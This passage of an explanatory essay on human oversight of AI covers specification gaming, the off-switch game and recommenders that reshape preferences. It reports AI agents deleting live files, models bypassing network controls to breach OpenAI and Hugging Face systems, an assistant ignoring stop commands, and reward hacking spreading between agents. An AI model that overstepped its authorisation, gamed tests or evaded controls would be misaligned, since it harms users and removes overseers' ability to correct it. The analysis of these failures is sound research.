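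Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five types: the machine's components, the process around it, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as laws or social pressure. One of their cases is the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, which involved an ordinary alarm system rather than AI. The detector worked, but its message said only "fire", without the exact place, which was an interface failure. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. The process required a guard to make a six-minute climb to the attic before anyone called the fire brigade, and the guard went up the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, which Chiodo and colleagues put down to a lack of courage. Under French practice, an outside circumstance, alarms did not call the fire brigade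 automatically, and over thirty minutes passed before anyone called it. Such a case could easily be recorded as "human error", though four of the five types played a part.

### When the person and the machine both act

In the claims office, the person can overrule the software, and that decision is final. In some other systems, the machine can counter the person's decision. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, argues that an automated system working with an operator is a potential second decision-maker, and that engineers tend to mistake conflicts between the two for ordinary faults. Wen separates conflicts of observation, interpretation and action. Typically the person and the machine observe a situation differently, then interpret it differently, then take incompatible actions, but a conflict can also start at the second or third stage.

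Wen measures an observation conflict as the gap between the human's and the machine's readings. This gap equals the machine's errors, from sensor faults or cyberattacks, minus the human's errors, from mistakes or sabotage, so equal errors cancel out. If a faulty sensor shows a half-full tank as 70% full and the operator relies only on its display, there is no conflict, though both are wrong. A claims officer who reads only the software's summary is in the same position. Wen also gives formulas for the probability and severity of conflicts but no data to support them, and accepts that human interpretation is hard to quantify.

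The Boeing 737 MAX is Wen's most serious example. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, used a fixed rule, not AI, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Wen writes that a sensor fault set off the software, which pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilot from pulling up. The pilots could counter each push, but the software then pushed again.

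The pilots kept their formal authority. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe the software before the first crash. Boeing had told airlines about it by the second crash, and the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019 found that the crew did cut power to the motors the software was using to move the tail. But at that speed they could not adjust the tail by hand, and once the motors had power again, the software pushed the nose down again. When pilots and software work against each other, effective authority depends on which can respond faster and keep responding longer, and software has the advantage of not tiring.

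Wen thinks that people should have priority over AI because AI makes no value judgements, and suggests promptly referring conflicts to a human third party. That could work in a claims office, but pilots in a dive have no time for it. Human priority is also not always safer. Douer and Meyer mention automatic emergency braking, which overrides drivers when they have no time to respond. Its designers decided in advance that the brake has priority in one narrow situation. MCAS was also meant for a narrow situation, but a single faulty sensor could make the software act outside it.

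### Whether the signer always decides

A sceptic could say that the signer decided in all these cases, because they could have refused to sign. The insurer can't reject a claim without the officer's signature. The officer knows this, and trusting the software is also a choice. Excusing people because they relied heavily on the software might also lead them to rely on it more.

This is partly right, since the officer does decide which 20 files to check and whether to tell a manager that 200 a day is too many. But the officer has only formal authority over the other 180 files, because the working day leaves no time to find a good reason for refusing a recommendation. Refusing without a reason produces the third insurer's results.

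An officer who has time to review a recommendation but skims it anyway could have had real influence on the decision. The objection is therefore strong against that officer and weak against an overloaded one, so it matters what the signer had to work with. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

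Staff may have the right to override an algorithm but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories. Its advisers could formally override the result, but heavy workloads, little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from above often left them unable to do so, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor. Sometimes staff don't have even the formal right. In the financial workplaces covered by *From Tool to Agent* (2026), the system made the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers. A customer who saw only the employee could easily have thought the employee had made it.

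If people have least influence when they check at the end, one answer is to give them authority earlier. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose steps that a person must complete before the software can continue. In their example, researchers sort interview texts into categories. An AI may suggest categories, but a person must accept, change or reject each one. The AI that applies the categories can't start until people have recorded that they tested the finished set in discussion. For the insurer, this might mean that staff write the grounds for refusing a claim and the software can't add to them. Lehle and Kaesmayr haven't tested the idea on working staff. It would also do little about a misread file, because the correct grounds would still be applied to the wrong facts.

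### The people decided about

The claimant has no formal authority over the claim and may have little idea what would have changed the result. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that debates about human oversight focus on the professional who uses a system, such as a judge or caseworker, and neglect whether the person subject to the judgement has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it.

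Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit for how people enter a life-changing path. People opt when they face the choice as their own and know what it rules out. They convert when something moves them into a new outlook without giving them a real choice. They drift when they take small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. Ji calls it an illusion of opting when an AI system leaves the outward signs of choice in place while people are converting or drifting. Suppose an employment office's software puts a woman in a category that qualifies only for short courses, and her adviser has no time to question it. She picks one of the three courses offered. The file records that the adviser approved the category and that she chose the course, though neither of them considered the two-year qualification she might have preferred.

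Ji notes that failing to appeal can also be mistaken for acceptance. If half of the first insurer's 9.2 wrong decisions a day are refusals, and one in ten of those claimants appeals, the insurer receives about one justified appeal every two days. Managers could take so few appeals as a sign that the system works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against this reading, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. It recommends checking how easy it is to appeal and whether a different person reviews the case.

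Ji also proposes that institutions record the assumptions behind a recommendation and offer people a way back when a path the system steered them towards turns out badly. The argument is philosophical and rests on a few cases, and people drifted into careers long before software ranked them. It is also hard to test, because what matters to Ji is how someone entered a path, and a person who drifted into one may be quite happy there. Most insurance claims are not life-changing decisions in Ji's sense. But Ji's point that the same mistake does more harm to people with little money and few trusted advisers applies to small decisions too, and those people are probably also less likely to appeal.

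## Goals set by people and pursued in unintended ways

Giving people authority earlier, as Lehle and Kaesmayr propose, helps only if the instructions people write at the start match what they want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

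Wiener expected such results wherever two very different agencies pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. He also wrote that people who can't interfere in time with a fast machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, with tactics nobody had foreseen. He compared the person in charge of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to press a stop button.

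AI researchers use the term specification gaming for one form of this problem, in which a system meets the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Using human judges doesn't always prevent this. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it.

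The same ability also produces good solutions that nobody had thought of, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a strong algorithm can exploit a small mistake in an objective that a weaker one would never find. An instruction that has worked for years could therefore fail after an upgrade, even if its wording hasn't changed.

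### Four sources of the gap

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete instruction | The instruction leaves out something the person cares about | In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a broom fetches water and nobody has told it when to stop |
| Measurable stand-in | A score replaces the real aim, and the two come apart | A program in a boat-racing game circles endlessly, hitting the same point-scoring blocks, and never finishes the race |
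| Ambiguous permission | The aim is clear, but the limits on how to reach it are not | An agent looking into a display fault takes over the user's web browser |
| Goal mislearned in training | The instruction is right, but training has produced a different aim | Software that should refuse incomplete files learns to refuse small clinics |

The browser example comes from *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison had asked an agent to look through some code for the cause of a stray scrollbar, then left the room. When he came back, it was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari, which he had never told it to do. It did no harm and he watched with fascination, but someone with private messages open in that browser might have been uncomfortable.

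Suppose an insurer trains software on past refusals, and nearly all the incomplete files came from small clinics. If the software learned to refuse files from small clinics instead of incomplete files, it would still pass tests on similar files. The fault would appear only when a large clinic sent an incomplete file or a small clinic sent a complete one.

These four problems need different remedies. A longer instruction can fix an incomplete one, but it does little when the goal is a stand-in, because people use stand-ins when they can't measure what they want. The Medicare companies, for example, have their pay tied to requests that don't lead to payment. Ambiguous permission calls for limits on the methods a system may use. If training has produced the wrong goal, the user can't correct it by rewording a request that was already right. The categories overlap, though. The bottle factory's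 instruction is incomplete because it ignores demand, and productivity is also a stand-in for profit. Krakovna and colleagues add that a system may raise its score by changing what people want, for example by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easy to reach.

### Why more optimisation can make things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when a small omission from a machine's objective is harmful, even if the machine still does most of what people want. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing forever. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps optimizing for them as long as it can. Because the omitted attributes don't count toward the objective, the machine can take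 resources from them to increase the others.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those two in the objective. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system raises the two listed scores at the same pace:

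| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises at every stage, but total value rises only at first, so anyone who checked early would conclude that the system worked. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about a seventh as much. When all the scores are 5, diversity falls as fast as revenue rises, and when revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, it falls seven times as fast. The final step improves the objective by 1% and reduces total value by nearly 12%.

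In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because no score can fall below zero. The general theorem shows that if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually push total value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the designers listed and whatever method the machine uses. The theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, than the one before, as is true of many things people value.

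Several of the theorem's assumptions can fail in practice. Attributes left out of the objective may not compete with the listed ones. For example, a clinic that measures only infections might also shorten its patients' stays. Real systems also don't have to optimise without end, and a designer who stopped the recommender at 20 would have done very well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the theorem among several works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

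People can also change the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value will rise if the objective always lists the attributes that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for people to revise the list in time. The last condition is a form of loose coupling. If the machine may waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. Another remedy is a machine that leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged, but they acknowledge that this is hard to build when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone.

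The assumption of a short list seems to fit current AI least well. A language model gets its instructions in ordinary words and was trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, so it can fill in much of what a user leaves out. Evidence is needed to show how much it fills in and whether it acts on it.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-option data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The existing script couldn't refresh the copy, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script. The new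 script had a safeguard that protected the linked folders but missed the folders nested inside them.

It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The agent then posted a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something" and listed the damage. This account relies on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. None of the four sources explains the incident well, because the instruction was clear and covered exactly what went wrong. The incident was mostly a programming mistake by an agent that had chosen a dangerous method without asking.

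Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. The model suggested code to check whether an agent was still running, and he told it the code was far too complicated. It then reviewed its own work. Anthropic's software flagged the job as risky and switched to an older model, which tested whether the script would refuse to delete Guillemot's home directory. The script refused, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped it too late, though he recovered most of his data from other records.

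The most serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models became "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test's solution, which was a proxy for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

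The agent's message to Craig was useful because he could check it against his disk. An agent's account of its motives can't be checked that way, and Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. Breunig was discussing users who suspected Claude of quietly ruining their projects. They had some grounds for distrust, because developers can also set a model's goals, and Anthropic had built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that limited its help with machine-learning work without telling the user. Anthropic withdrew them only after criticism.

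### How often it happens

News coverage is a poor guide to how often this happens. AI companies publish some rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that the company monitored inside its own organisation. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 gives a similar figure and adds that the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In both cases, Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

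A rate of one response in 10,000 affects a larger share of tasks, because agents produce many responses per task. If a task takes 100 responses and the risk is the same each time, almost 1% of tasks would be affected. The actual rate could be lower, since Anthropic says "fewer than", or higher, since monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

Failure rates are much higher in tests designed to provoke the behaviour, and they have fallen quickly. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an April 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of a set of tests for destructive actions, and the later Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. But when testers wrote the opening of its reply, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18–25% of cases. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives models a difficult or impossible task and records whether they go beyond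 the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is an improvement on a failure that OpenAI already knew about, but a test built after one incident may miss other kinds of failure. The companies are also evaluating their own models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

These tests mostly examine one model at a time, although agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault,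 or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The ban on cheating was still in place, but the sentence seems to have worked as permission.

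When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if nothing had yet marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had already been marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

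An "accepted" label may signal what the system tolerates, which is Vaid's preferred explanation. Agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest work always fails, which probably accounts for much of the copying after a rejection. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance.

The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied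 cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

### When an agent should wait for a person

An agent that is unsure whether its user would approve of an action can ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when it has a reason to. In the paper's model, a machine is considering an action worth U to a person. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

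Acting at once is worth the average value, E[U]. Without the person, then, the best the machine can do is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and she knows what the action is worth to her and decides rationally, she allows it when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) in each case, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, it follows that

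E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

A machine never does worse by waiting for a rational person to decide whether to switch it off, and it does strictly better whenever its planned action might be either good or bad. A machine that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting, and it would have a reason to disable its off switch if it estimated that the person might press it by mistake.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that looks like old copies. With probability 0.7 the folder does hold old copies, and deleting it is worth 10. With probability 0.3 it holds live files, and deleting it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so an agent with nobody to ask would go ahead. Waiting for a person to review the deletion has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the bad deletions.

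If she reaches the wrong decision with probability q, whether the deletion is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − q) − 6q = 7 − 13q. This is more than 1, the value without her, until q reaches 6/13, or about 46%, so even a rather poor judge is worth asking. But if she approves everything, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, the same as without her. A reviewer like the claims officer, who checks a tenth of the proposals and catches 80% of the bad ones among them, raises the value only to 1.48, even if the officer never stops a good one.

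The agent's confidence matters just as much. If it were 99% sure that the folder held old copies, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1q, so it would do better to bypass anyone who erred more than about 2% of the time. This is true whether or not the confidence is justified. Craig's agent did not recognise the links for what they were, according to TechRadar, so it would have had little reason to ask.

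Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They accept that some people should not be given an off switch, such as a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. Wiener had seen the same conflict in ancient slaveholders, who wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient but could not fully have both.

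*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. Other assumptions are harder to relax. The machine must pursue what is good for the person, which a model trying to obtain a test solution does not do. The person must also know what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who see only part of the situation. In the example above, someone who sees only the folder's name can do no better than approve everything, for a value of 1. Asking also carries no penalty in the game, but Claude Code users who face a stream of prompts have evidently found it a burden.

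An off switch also has to work. In February 2026, the Meta AI safety researcher Summer Yue gave the assistant OpenClaw access to her main mailbox after it had behaved well on a test account, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language news report *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop.

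### Joint failures or AI failures

It is unclear whether the people in these cases contributed to the outcome, so Wiener's view of man and machine as partners in "a joint enterprise" may not fit. Craig told the agent to leave the originals alone, but it destroyed them. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models were given the same rule and the same record but behaved very differently, so the difference must lie in the models. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analysis of its internal workings indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Clearer instructions would do little to prevent actions that a model already recognises as transgressive.

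The case for a joint failure comes from keeping the model the same and changing what people do. Vaid did this with one sentence about acceptance, and the number of agents that cheated rose from 4 of 68 to 30. People take part when they set the goal and the access that goes with it, clarify the goal, and accept the result. People made both the faulty test that nobody checked and the rule that rewarded passing it, even though nobody asked for cheating.

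If any human contribution is enough, every AI failure becomes a joint one, because somebody always chose to run the system. A stricter test is whether the harm would still have happened if the person had done what a sensible person could have known to do at the time. By that test, the AI caused the harm in Craig's case, but a human contribution made it larger. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* quotes the developer's admission of not properly using GitHub, where a copy of the project would have survived. The more careful code that Guillemot rejected would probably not have saved his home directory, because it was meant to protect folders still in use, but a daily backup would have. At OpenAI, people lowered the safeguards on purpose and left weaknesses in shared systems for the models to find, so that failure was clearly joint.

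Yue's case is the hardest to call joint, because she had tried the assistant on a spare account first and she told it to stop when it went wrong.

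## Algorithms that shape what people choose

Choice shaping means influencing what people choose by selecting, ordering or framing their options, or by changing their preferences over time. Yue could see OpenClaw deleting her messages and object, but a person whose options are chosen by a system may see nothing to object to. By the measure of effective authority used for the claims officer, a jobseeker who picks freely from three courses has complete authority over her choice, no matter who or what selected those courses.

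### Four ways to shape a choice

The simplest way an algorithm can shape people's choices is to filter their options. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions took one side of a question. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant offered them a slanted set to choose from. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its findings apply mainly to assistants that push a view.

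Ordering and defaults can shape choices without removing any options. If an app lists its business partner first among ten restaurants, people who stop at the first acceptable one won't see those further down. An AI's draft is a default because it stands if the person changes nothing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them based on their own paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of the proposal from 0 to 100. When asked to edit the text until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Good drafts could explain some of this, but the share was below 30% for every type of input, and a rating alone doesn't include the writer's reasons.

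Unlike persuasion, which gives people reasons to choose an option, framing changes how the option looks. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes research in which a short statement presented an AI's motive as good, evil or neutral. The statement changed how people saw and dealt with the AI, although the model was the same in every case.

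Repeated use of an algorithm can change people's own judgement as well as their individual choices. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. This is evidence about perception, and it is harder to test whether tastes change in the same way.

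### Information, nudging, manipulation and coercion

Suppose an app helps a customer choose among eight electricity tariffs. If it calculates what each would have cost him last year, it gives him information he can check and use for or against any tariff. If it preselects the cheapest and lets him change it with one tap, it nudges him. If it invents a deadline to rush him into the most expensive tariff, it manipulates him, because it works by misleading him. If the company threatens to cut off his supply unless he takes that tariff, it coerces him, because he knows what the company is doing but has no acceptable way to refuse.

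Choice shaping includes nudges and manipulation. It also includes providing information when an app decides which facts to leave out. The term is neutral, since good teachers shape choices too.

The line between a nudge and manipulation depends partly on how hard it is to say no. Ibrahim and colleagues review "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into actions, often harmful ones, that they would not otherwise take. One study they cite looked at people who wanted to keep their ChatGPT conversations out of future training. Users had to either give up their chat history or find a request form inside a page of frequently asked questions. None of the study's participants managed to keep both their history and their privacy.

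Ibrahim and colleagues call a design harmful if its effects are harmful, whatever the designer intended, because intentions are hard to establish. That seems right for systems that learn, since they can learn to steer people without anyone at the company intending it. Many everyday definitions of manipulation would exclude these cases because they require an intention to mislead.

### How an optimiser comes to change people's tastes

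A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But if the designers wanted the recommender to make better predictions, making users more predictable is a form of cheating.

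Many systems learn only from immediate results, which hides the reward for changing people, because that reward arrives later. Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in the training method can reveal it. They built a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

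Defecting always earns an agent half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. An agent that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms mostly did. Krueger and colleagues then kept the scoring rule the same but added an outer process, which trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had happened to cooperate earlier now scored better, so the process copied them and cooperation spread.

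Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. The system chose the top article, each article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer process, predictions improved sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Only systems that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra change, which suggests that the problem grows with ability. The researchers tried to prevent it by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not on the news site. Because they built the shifting interests into the simulation, it shows how a recommender could change people's tastes but doesn't estimate how much real recommenders do.

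Other systems are designed to plan ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him scores −100 but makes him enjoy them, so each later one scores +100. The total is zero over two steps and +100 over three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will change his preferences.

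A smaller example shows how the choice of measure matters. Suppose an app shows a man one video a day for three days. He likes gardening videos, and each scores 1. A betting video on the first day scores 0, but it changes his tastes, and every betting video after that scores 3.

| Videos shown | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total by his tastes on the day | Total by his first tastes | Total by his last tastes |
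|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Betting | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

An app that adds up each day's score will show the user betting videos, because doing so totals 6 and the alternative totals 3, even though his original tastes would give that course a score of zero. Nobody told the app to change his tastes, and its objective does not include them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two sets of preferences and no way back from the second. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. In this example, the average is 3 after the change and 1 without it.

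Planning only one day ahead would fix this case, since gardening then scores 1 and betting 0, but over two days betting already scores 3 and gardening 2. A short-sighted system would also favor clickbait because it gets the most clicks today, ignoring the later loss of readers' trust in the site. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for that reason.

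### Whose preferences should count

In the standard model, a system maximises the sum of its rewards R(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a), where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, so somebody has to say which θ does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find fault with all of them. Six of them can be tried on the man with the videos:

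| Judge by | What the app shows | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His tastes at each moment | Betting, 6 to 3 | It pays to change his tastes |
| His tastes at the end | Betting, 9 to 3 | It pays even more, because his starting view counts for nothing |
| His tastes at the start | Gardening, 3 to 0 | The app holds him to them even if he has good reason to change |
| The tastes he would have had without the app | Gardening, if he would not have changed | The app can't help him improve on them |
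| His reflective tastes, the ones he would have if informed and calm | Depends on who works them out | Someone else decides what he really wants |
| Only what every set of tastes prefers to leaving him alone | No betting, since his first tastes object | Often nothing is allowed |

If the videos showed opera instead of betting and the scores stayed the same, many people would want the app to show them to the user, because learning to love opera sounds enriching. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that they could retell his story so that the influence seemed desirable. Because the scores are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only the scores will give the right answer in both.

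Judging by later preferences is appealing because people usually know more afterwards. Chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, with people rating an answer after reading it. By then the answer may have flattered them or hidden its weak points, and the rating rewards this.

Judging an algorithm by people's earlier preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek dreams of being a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to hate it, so it would change his preferences by acting on his original ones. Ji borrows a related problem from the philosopher L. A. Paul: some experiences change what a person values, so nobody can fully judge them in advance. A student choosing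 a career, for example, can't yet know what it will be like to be the person who has the job, even if she can estimate her chance of getting it.

Reflective preferences come closest to what most people mean by someone's real interests, and they could count against the betting and in favour of the opera. But it matters who works them out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) holds that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's may disempower them, however good its intentions. Pursuing the preferences a person approves on reflection can also change those preferences, as it did Derek's.

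Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Reflective preferences may work better as a standard for criticising a system afterwards than as an objective to give it. Before showing the man any betting videos, an app could also ask whether he would like to become someone who watches them. This would settle many cases, though not the opera one.

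### What experiments on writing and persuasion found

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions toward the view that social media is good for society in one group, and toward the view that it is bad in the other.

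People with a biased writing assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. On the full scale, the effects were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one. Laziness explains part of the change in the writing, because people who finished quickly followed the assistant more, but those who took four to six minutes were also influenced. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so most were not just accepting its suggestions.

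A follow-up study by a team that included Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University appeared in March 2026. Its two preregistered experiments covered several social issues and 2,582 people, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Attitudes again shifted towards the AI's side, which Naaman calls "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. The same arguments had less effect as static text, so something about writing with the assistant adds to the influence. Attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested words, as Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports. Naaman had also worked on the 2023 study, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

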